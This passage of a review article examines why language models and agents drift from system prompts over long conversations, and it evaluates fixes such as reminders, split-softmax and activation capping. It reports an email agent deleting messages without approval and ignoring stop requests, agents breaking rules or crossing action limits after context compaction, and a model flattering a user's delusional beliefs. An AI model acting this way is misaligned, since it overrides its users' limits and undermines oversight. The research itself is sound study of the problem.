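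Li and colleagues prepared 100 system prompts, each with its own probe question and scoring program. The prompts set a language, a character, an answer format, a way of answering multiple-choice questions, or facts to remember. Some probes deliberately made compliance harder. For example, a chatbot told to be joyful had to describe its most disappointing experience.

The researchers averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. The researchers also asked the model its partner's probe question and scored the answer with the partner's program. These scores rose, so the model was taking on its partner's instruction. It never saw the partner's system prompt, so it can only have picked up the behavior from the partner's messages.

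The researchers repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instruction hadn't caused the drift. They suspect that the model attends less to its system prompt as the conversation gets longer.

The test is dated, and its design may exaggerate the effect. Two copies of one model can imitate each other, while a human customer wouldn't usually start to write like the bot.

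### Compliance in conversations of up to 50 turns

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested two open models from Google and two from Meta in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns. They used 28 instructions that a program can check. Some concerned style, such as answering in three sentences or starting each reply with a certain word, and others concerned security or banned content, such as never using a password or the word "hate".

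The researchers used prewritten questions and answers for most of each conversation to control whether the earlier replies followed the instruction. In one experiment, every prewritten reply followed it except one, five turns before the final test question. The model itself answered the questions in between. The table shows the percentage of final answers that followed the instruction.

| Model and type of instruction | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
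|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, all | 55.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, all | 73.9 | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, style | 83.8 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, security and banned content | 65.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 |

The smaller Gemma model was unreliable at every length, so its failures aren't drift. The larger one was better in short conversations but much worse in long ones, and nearly all of its decline was in style. The longer conversations contained more compliant replies before the bad one, so a shortage of good examples can't explain the decline.

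The results for security and banned content may look stable partly because a model can pass many of those tests without following the instruction. For instance, an explanation of gene therapy is unlikely to contain the password "green". Half of the test questions were harmless like this, and the other half were harder, such as asking for the color of grass. A model that no longer followed the instruction at all might therefore still pass about half of the tests, only slightly below the 58% at 50 turns.

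The 50-turn conversations averaged about 4,700 tokens, less than 0.5% of a one-million-token context window. A model can therefore stop following an instruction long before its context window is full.

Another experiment compared conversations in which the earlier replies all followed the instruction, all broke it, or were left unedited. All four models did best when the earlier replies had followed the instruction and much worse when those replies had broken it. When the earlier replies complied, the two smaller models usually did too, even if the conversation never stated the instruction, because they could copy the pattern. Drift could therefore reinforce itself, because once the parcel bot has given some relationship advice, those replies become examples for its next one.

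Robinette and colleagues put the instruction in the user's first message rather than in a system prompt, so the percentages may not apply to system prompts. Their setup also required the model to recover from a bad reply, and models might do better in conversations without one.

Models lose more accuracy over a long conversation when they have several rules to follow. Kutomanov cites results from SEQUOR, a test in which a model must follow rules for 50 turns while another model judges it. The rules are taken from real conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns with one rule, by more than 38% with several rules from the start, and by more than 40% when the user introduced the rules one at a time. Replacing a rule mid-conversation brought accuracy back to its initial level, but it then declined faster than before.

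### Does drift level off?

Gemma 2 27B lost little further compliance between 25 and 50 turns, mainly because its style compliance was already close to zero. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) give a more encouraging explanation in *Drift No More?*, claiming that drift levels off because a model that has moved away from its goal tends to move back. They also claim that reminders can lower the level at which drift settles.

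The researchers measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference for good behavior, given the same conversation. In the main test, the model had to rewrite a passage eight times, each time in exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. The user pushed harder and harder for a conversational style, for example by asking for a personal anecdote.

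Let D be the divergence at one turn and ΔD its change by the next turn. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line,

ΔD = a + bD.

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The expected change is zero when a + bD = 0, so the estimated stable level is −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, which gives a stable level of 20.4. When the researchers repeated the original rules at turns 3 and 6, the estimate fell to 17.6. The table includes the other models for which they give estimates.

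| Model | Level without reminders | Slope b | Level with reminders | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | −0.96 | 0.6 | −1.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 14.8 | −1.05 | 15.7 | −1.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.4 | −1.43 | 17.6 | −2.44 |

For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose slightly with reminders. A bigger problem with the method is that a negative slope doesn't show that anything pulls the model back toward its goal. If a die is rolled repeatedly, the roll after a six is 2.5 lower on average, and the roll after a one is 2.5 higher. A line fitted to these changes has a = 3.5 and b = −1, which gives a "stable level" of 3.5 even though each roll is independent of the last. Most of the slopes in the table are close to −1, which is what random variation around a fixed average would produce.

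The slope of −2.44 also means that the fitted equation would not settle at 17.6. At each turn, the equation multiplies the distance from 17.6 by one plus the slope, or −1.44. A divergence one point above 17.6 would be 1.44 points below it at the next turn and about 2.1 points above it at the turn after that, and the swings would keep growing. The reduction from 20.4 is therefore weak evidence that reminders lower a stable level of drift.

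The runs are also too short to rule out a slow increase. Eight turns contain only seven changes, and the paper's rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be if each line used exactly seven points. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, the residuals around the fitted line have a standard deviation of 4.3. With that much noise, a steady rise of half a point per turn could easily go undetected over eight turns.

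Divergence from GPT-4.1 also mixes drift with ordinary differences between models. A model could follow all three rules throughout and still have a high divergence because it prefers different words. If GPT-4.1 and the tested model both drifted toward a casual style, their divergence could stay low. A direct count of broken rules would avoid this problem. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B had to keep its responses to 100 to 130 words. It wrote 118 words at first, then 170 and 160, then 125 after a reminder.

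Dongre and colleagues also tested models that played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal and personality. Divergence again did not grow steadily. Reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings of the replies by 16% to 27%. The ratings suggest that reminders helped, whether or not divergence settles at a stable level as the theory predicts.

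*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that drift did not level off within a longer conversation. Four models played a student with symptoms of ADHD. Without reminders, their average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 messages, and it was still falling at the end. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so drift is not limited to older models.

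Leins and colleagues point out that their result doesn't directly contradict the stable-level theory, because they compared each model with its own early behavior and not with GPT-4.1. A customer who wants to book a flight also keeps bringing the conversation back to the task, while the friend in their test never restated the student's symptoms. The decline may also have happened because a student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again. The judges rated only the latest four messages, so they would have counted not repeating it as a weaker symptom.

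### Agents with a goal to keep

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as programs for editing files or buying shares, to work on a task, often for many steps without a person checking each one. Its system prompt usually gives it a goal, and goal drift is a gradual departure from that goal. A tester can measure goal drift from the agent's actions without a judge model.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Some stocks served one goal and some the other, but none served both. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell.

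The drift score compares the agent's investments with those it makes when nothing pushes it away from its goal. If it normally invests 80% of its available budget in line with the goal but only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The pressure came from news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly told the agent to change its goal.

With profit as the goal and a plain system prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had final scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. A score above 0.9 means that an agent that would otherwise have invested its whole budget for profit put less than 10% of it into profitable stocks. With emissions as the goal, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

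Drift was minimal when the system prompt described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one completely. This wording helped the more capable models most, possibly because they had taken the emails as information about what the fund wanted, which the plain prompt didn't rule out. Some of the apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction.

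A stronger prompt was less effective when the agent had to change its behavior during the task. In another test, the final goal was to minimize emissions, but the agent first had to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell the high-emission stocks and invest in low-emission ones.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all its old ones. The other agents also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. In the version without pressure, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only low-emission stocks but increasingly kept its old ones.

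Arike and colleagues also tested whether the length of the text alone could explain the failures. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than after a real profit phase. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of these replies. The agents seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier replies, much as the chatbots did in the tests by Robinette and colleagues. But most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

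The simulation was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare newer models. They also note that real agents can produce millions of tokens in a task, far more than any agent did in their test.

### Newer agents and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and an even more explicit system prompt. It scored the agent's current holdings instead of all its past purchases, so an agent that corrected its mistakes could return to a drift score of zero. GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift over 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations.

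The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still set the original goal, but the history was full of actions that went against it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept acting against that goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

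A conversation can also pass from one model to another in ordinary use. For example, when a safety classifier sends a request to a weaker Claude model and the user later switches back, the stronger model continues from a history that the weaker one partly wrote. The test used an extreme history of this kind, so it doesn't show how often such a switch causes drift in practice.

In the task that required a change of goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on the temporary goal. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. In the earlier test, agents' stated goals had closely matched their drift scores, but here models that named the right goal didn't always act on it.

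Unclear instructions again explained some of the failures. When the system prompt didn't say that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. The other models behaved about the same either way, so a clearer prompt didn't generally solve the problem.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents that give priority to the system prompt are less likely to drift. They placed a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt and applied no other pressure. If an agent followed the user in this test, the user's instruction had overridden the system prompt from the start, so the agent hadn't drifted. The table compares this test with the other two for the standard versions of the models and the GPT-5 models.

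| Model | User contradicts the goal at the start | 30 quarters of pressure | Takes over a drifting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Follow the system prompt in every run | No drift | Recover |
| Qwen3-235B | Follows the system prompt more often than the models below | No drift | Continues to drift |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually follows the user | No drift | Continues to drift |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually follows the user | No drift | Drifts to some extent |

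Claude and Gemini kept to their goal through 30 quarters of indirect pressure, but usually gave it up when the user directly told them to. Qwen resisted the direct instruction better but was easily misled by a bad history. How well an agent handles conflicting instructions therefore doesn't predict how well it will keep to its goal over a long task, or vice versa.

An agent's own history can also outweigh a new instruction. In another experiment, the same model pursued profit for 15 quarters, after which the researchers edited the system prompt to make the goal minimizing emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. A company that edits a system prompt while an agent is working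 may therefore have to start a new run for the change to take effect.

These results come from ten runs per experiment in one simulated fund, and outcomes often varied between runs. To test whether the pattern held elsewhere, Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed it to treat the most seriously ill first. The effect of taking over a drifting run depended strongly on the setting.

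Abandoning the goal in the emergency room would be drift by their definition, although most people would probably prefer it. A model's values from training may therefore affect which instructions it abandons. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports this pattern in three models that wrote software. They readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but tended to keep instructions that supported these values. Violations generally became more frequent over time, especially under pressure, so an agent that passed a check at the start of a task could still break the same instruction later.

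## Why do models drift from their instructions?

Drift has several possible causes, and researchers haven't yet compared them all on the same model. The clearest case is when the software deletes the instruction while shortening a long conversation. When the instruction is still there, the content of the conversation seems to affect drift more than its length does, but the evidence is mixed.

### Less attention to the system prompt

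A model's attention heads bring in information from earlier text. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and its weights add up to one. Li and colleagues suggest that models drift because the system prompt gets a smaller and smaller share of this weight. They define the share as

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,m),

where m is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α(t,i) is the weight a head gives to token i when the text is t tokens long.

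In 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that π(t), the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt, stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If a head spread its attention evenly, this share would instead fall with every new token, because it would equal m/t, where m is the length of the system prompt and t is the length of the whole text so far. A 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a text of 2,000.

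They explain the drift geometrically. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. The arrows in a trained network tend to point in similar directions, so they lie within a narrow cone. Attention adds arrows together with positive weights, so their sum stays within the cone. The model's own words therefore stay close to the directions of the system prompt. A user's words can point elsewhere, which widens the cone, so the system prompt takes up a smaller part of it.

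The proof covers a simplified network and describes the size of the cone, not π(t) itself, so it only makes the pattern plausible. It shows that enough user tokens in random directions would widen the cone until it filled the whole space. LLaMA2-chat-70B uses arrows with 8,192 dimensions, and filling that space takes at least 8,193 arrows. A LLaMA 2 model can process only about half that many tokens at once, so this extreme case can't explain drift within eight rounds.

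The attention measurements come from a single head of the 7B model, while the main drift measurements come from the 70B model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that drift and falling attention occur together. To test whether more attention to the system prompt would reduce drift, they developed split-softmax, which changes the prompt's share of attention in every head from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. It then scales down the weights of the other tokens to keep the total at one. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20% and a share of 25% becomes 50%, so smaller shares get a larger relative boost.

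Split-softmax was tested on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations with five system prompts. Because the method can damage other abilities, it was compared with two alternatives at settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as the alternatives. But it did best in the early turns, while repeating the system prompt worked better in the later ones. If falling attention were the main cause of drift, we might expect split-softmax to have its biggest advantage late in the conversation.

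Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax on small Llama models, including versions of the method that changed only some of the middle layers, and saw little improvement. Most of their tests are short, so attention to the system prompt may not have had time to fall. But they also tested models on long series of distracting examples, where the method should have had more to correct. The positive result for split-softmax so far comes from one older model and five prompts.

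In the trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, a long message of filler usually caused much less drift than real work of the same length. This is evidence against the idea that any long text dilutes the instruction. It doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' version, in which attention to the instruction falls between turns, because the filler arrived in a single message.

### Evidence from earlier turns

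Models tend to copy their earlier replies, so another possible explanation is that they use each turn as evidence of how the next one should look.

We can express this in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the bot follows its instruction divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the system prompt alone gives log-odds of +4, and each turn of casual chat adds −0.5. Eight turns then cancel the prompt:

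| Turns of casual chat | Log-odds | Probability of following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 98% |
| 4 | +2 | 88% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −4 | 2% |

Every turn has the same effect on the log-odds, but the first four turns lower the probability of following the instruction by 10 points and the next four lower it by 38. A bot could therefore seem stable in a short test and fail soon afterward. The theory also predicts that each reply that follows the instruction makes the next reply more likely to follow it.

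Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula of this kind:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

Here b is the model's initial leaning toward a behavior, N is the number of examples of that behavior in the context, and m is the strength of any activation steering. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's answers. The exponent 1 − α is below one, so each new example adds less than the one before. Equal steps per turn are therefore a simplification. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of turns and the first turn still added −0.5, canceling the prompt's effect would take 64 turns.

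Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions with answers that fit a certain personality, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. They measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way, and fitted a formula to the results, leaving out some steering strengths. The formula's predictions for those strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behavior. It also predicted how many examples it took for the new personality to become more likely than the old one, with a correlation of 0.97.

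These results support the idea that evidence adds up and can cause a sudden change. But all the examples pointed in the same direction, and the researchers didn't test how a system prompt wears off in an ordinary chat.

The distractor cases of Mu and colleagues are closer to that situation. Each of the 504 cases gave a model a realistic system prompt and 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play. Half of the cases presented the examples as separate exchanges between user and assistant, and the other half as a single user message. The separate exchanges generally distracted a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B more than the single message did, and only they became more distracting as the number of examples grew.

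This fits the evidence theory, because separate exchanges show the assistant doing the unrelated task, while a list in a user's message doesn't. But it also fits the attention theory, because if attention to the system prompt falls between turns, spreading the examples over many turns should make it fall further.

The experiments by Robinette and colleagues distinguish the two theories better. Their models did much worse after replies that had broken the instruction, which a loss of attention alone wouldn't predict. However, Gemma 2 27B almost stopped following style instructions in the longest conversations, even though these contained the most good replies and only one bad one. If all replies counted equally, the model should have become more reliable. The evidence theory can explain this result only if recent turns count for much more than earlier ones, or if something else also weakened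 the instruction.

### Movement away from the assistant character

A model can also drift from the character its developer trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the activations from the answers in which the model actually played the role. They subtracted the average of these role averages from the model's average activations when it behaved normally, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

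Roles such as analyst and consultant lie near the assistant's end of this axis, while roles such as ghost and hermit lie near the other end. Pushing the activations along the axis also changes the model's behavior. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

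To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, a user increasingly believed they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen expressed doubts at first but later encouraged the user's beliefs, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

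The model's position along the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Some of this may reflect the topic, because a question about code looks different from a confession. Still, the result doesn't fit a steady buildup in which every earlier turn counts equally. A return to practical questions should bring the assistant character back, and in one case study it did.

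Moving away from the assistant character can make a model more likely to give harmful answers. In one experiment, a model answered a harmless question while playing a role, and then a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant character, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

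Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant's end. If h is the activation vector, v the direction of the axis with length one, and τ the lowest value allowed, the software replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h,v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. With τ = 5, a position of 3 moves up to 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at about the assistant's typical position.

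Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If 80% of responses were harmful at first, a 60% reduction would still leave 32%. The researchers also measured this reduction on prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona from the start, rather than on conversations that drifted gradually. For gradual drift, the evidence consists of a few case studies in which the capped model gave more careful replies.

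Lu and colleagues tested models without a system prompt, so they measured drift from the models' default character rather than from a developer's instructions. If the parcel bot gives a helpful answer about pizza, it breaks the company's rule but still behaves like an assistant. A customer who tells the bot about a personal crisis is more likely to cause drift from that default character.

### Where conversations between models settle

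If models drift toward particular styles, their conversations should end in similar ways regardless of the topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call such end points attractors. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of a model and others between different models. They used system prompts to assign one side to support a statement and the other to oppose it. To measure how far apart the replies were in meaning, they used another model to convert each reply into a list of 384 numbers.

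Ko and Geiping report that when models debated copies of themselves, each model's final replies ended up in a separate region. Their separation score compares the distances between two models' final replies with the spread of one model's replies. They take any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the formula always gives a score above 1 when the replies vary at all. Two completely overlapping regions with the same spread would score 2. Gemini Flash scored 4.08, but the others scored between 1.50 and 2.39, so most of the scores don't show that the regions are separate.

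Repeated runs that ended similarly are better evidence, and so are differences in style. For example, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Some of this is expected, because two replies from the same debate respond to the same arguments. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way toward where its partners usually ended up, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way, though the second figure comes only from debates with GPT-4o mini.

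The debates also provide direct evidence that models drift from their system prompts. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about their position. GPT models told to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, and several models moved toward neutral whichever side they had to defend, but Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

One proposed explanation for why conversations between models drift toward attractors is that each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's habits. If every reply made a habit 5% stronger, it would be about 2.7 times as strong after 20 replies. In an extreme example cited by Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. A human customer would usually interrupt this feedback by asking a practical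 question, such as when a parcel will arrive.

### When the instruction disappears

A model may also break an instruction because the instruction is no longer in its context. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the software has to shorten it, either by cutting part of the text, often the oldest messages, or by having a language model write a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls both methods context compaction. The software often compacts the context before the window is full, because models work less well with long inputs. After compaction, the model receives only the shortened version.

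In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox (Fortune, 2026), but in her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without her approval. According to Yue, whom Willison quotes, the larger inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction.

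Yue's explanation, that an instruction went missing, is plausible but incomplete. She sent messages such as "Stop don't do anything" while the agent was working, and it carried on. A missing instruction can't explain that, unless the software hadn't yet passed the new messages to the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and that she said she might have missed one.

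Controlled experiments give stronger evidence. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when they could see the full conversation. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When there was no rule, they carried out the request in 47% of cases, so compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

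Chen then checked whether the rule was still in the shortened text. The agents broke it in 38% of the cases where it was missing and in none of the cases where it remained. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed text of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't the cause, at least for that model. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that left the rule out. Putting the rule back into the same summary lowered the rate to zero.

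*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for limits on what an agent may do. Agents never crossed these limits when they had the full context or a summary that kept the limits, but crossed them in 87% of cases when the summary left them out.

Whether an agent follows a rule can therefore depend on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek. Each figure comes from only 15 cases, but the difference is large. Summary length also matters. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

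Summaries tend to preserve what the agent needs for its current task, which may not include an old rule about how to do it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Scores on coding tasks hardly changed, so a developer who looks only at them could miss the problem.

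The summarizing model's prompt may contribute to this. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares two such prompts. A general one from Anthropic asks for the current state of the work, the next steps and what the agent has learned, but it lacks the separate section for constraints found in the prompt used by Pi, another agent program.

Repeated compaction increases the risk of losing a rule. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, and the compactions are independent, it has a 59% chance of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

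A system prompt is safer if the software keeps it intact instead of summarizing it with the rest of the conversation. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a protected system message. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, by 45 when it was in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool. A parcel company's instruction in the system prompt might therefore survive compaction, while a customer's request not to leave packages with a neighbor is lost.

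### What training may contribute

Training may also make models prone to drift. Li and colleagues blame a mismatch between how models are trained and how they are used. They describe training as text continuation or feedback on single replies, whereas people use models in long conversations. If this explanation is right, training on long conversations in which the assistant keeps following its system prompt should reduce drift, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

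Mu and colleagues' training data shows this imbalance. Seven of its eight datasets contain only single exchanges, and the eighth contributes about 13% of the roughly 151,000 examples. However, this is a research mixture, and few companies publish details of how they train models to follow system prompts. Some newer models drift much less in the trading simulation, possibly because of better training data, but we can't tell without those details.

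Another possible cause is training that rewards models for pleasing the user. People may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more likely. Ko and Geiping note that researchers usually see training on human feedback as the reason models tend to agree with or flatter users. They also cite 2025 work by Liu and colleagues, which found that the loss of accuracy from this tendency builds up over several turns. The conversation in which Qwen encouraged a user's beliefs about AI sentience fits this explanation.

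A wish to please users doesn't explain all drift, because it would move a model toward what the user wants. LLaMA 2 stopped answering in French when nobody had asked it to stop, and agents with no user copied their own earlier mistakes. Readiness to obey users also doesn't always lead to drift, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in the trading tests by Menon and colleagues.

### How to tell the explanations apart

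Most of these explanations can be true at the same time. A model takes in evidence from earlier text through attention, so a smaller share of attention for the system prompt could be part of how new evidence outweighs it. Movement along the Assistant Axis could be the effect of that evidence on the model's activations. Training determines how strongly the model responds to the system prompt and to new evidence. Missing text is easier to identify, because a developer can check whether the instruction is still in the model's exact input.

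If it is, an experiment could hold the model, the system prompt, the final question and the number and length of turns constant. It would vary whether the earlier replies followed the instruction, whether the conversation was practical or emotional, and whether the user wanted the model to break the instruction. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When compliance should fall | What should restore it |
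|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | As turns accumulate, even if all earlier replies followed the instruction | Raising π(t) to its level in the first reply |
| Accumulating evidence | After replies that broke the instruction | Replacing those replies with ones that followed it |
| Movement of the assistant character | In emotional or philosophical conversations | Activation capping, or a return to practical questions |
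| Training to please the user | When the user wants something else | User messages that express no preference |

Split-softmax raises attention to the system prompt, which would also give the prompt's evidence more weight. An improvement from split-softmax alone therefore wouldn't show whether attention decay or accumulating evidence causes drift. A better test would use conversations in which every earlier reply followed the instruction, because the model should still drift if attention decay is the cause, but not if accumulating evidence is. Robinette and colleagues came closest to this test by editing the earlier replies, but they would also have had to measure attention and activations to find out what changed inside the model.

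## What keeps a model on its instructions, and which method works best?

Repeating the instructions during a conversation slows drift, and any developer can do this because it only requires adding text. Developers with access to the model's probabilities, activations or weights have more options, most of which work best when combined with a prompt. Few studies compare the methods on the same conversations, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgment.

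### A trial of reminders

Leins and colleagues, whose simulated student lost most of her ADHD symptoms over 28 messages, also tested five ways to prevent this. They ran 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of six conditions, four models and two versions of the student (one with frequent symptoms and one with occasional ones). In the control condition, nothing interrupted the conversation. In the other five, software inserted messages that only the model playing the student could see. There were three kinds of message:

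- the complete persona prompt, word for word
- a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt
- a new instruction of two to four sentences, which a monitoring model wrote to correct particular symptoms

After every four messages, four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms, which gave seven checkpoints per conversation. In the scheduled conditions, the software inserted its message after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. In the triggered conditions, it inserted the message after any checkpoint from 2 to 6 where the score differed from its first value by at least about 4.3 points.

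| Condition | First score | Last score | Change per checkpoint after the second | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
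| Monitor's instruction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages leave out the decline before checkpoint 2, which no intervention could have affected. In the control condition, this early decline accounted for about 8 of the 20 points lost. Over the whole conversation, the monitor's instructions reduced the average loss by 61%, the full persona by about a third and the short reminders by about a fifth.

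The software removed each message after one reply, so a schedule of three messages covered only 3 of the 10 replies after checkpoint 2. The effect wore off quickly. With the scheduled full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points when a message came between two checkpoints and fell by 5.2 when none did, although the average fall includes the steep early decline. The last scheduled message also came just before the last checkpoint, so the final scores were measured at a favorable moment for these conditions. A developer could leave the reminders in the conversation, but the trial didn't test this.

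In separate runs, Leins and colleagues inserted five scheduled messages instead of three. The total loss fell from 16.0 to 14.4 points with the short reminder, and only from 13.1 to 12.8 with the full persona.

Waiting for signs of drift before intervening had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The rates of decline differed by 0.11 points per checkpoint, which could easily be chance. Waiting also took more messages, with the median conversation receiving four full personas or five short reminders, compared with three on the schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that a trigger can respond only after the model has drifted, while a schedule can act earlier. Their threshold was also low enough for most conversations to cross it several times. A higher threshold would mean fewer messages but allow more drift.

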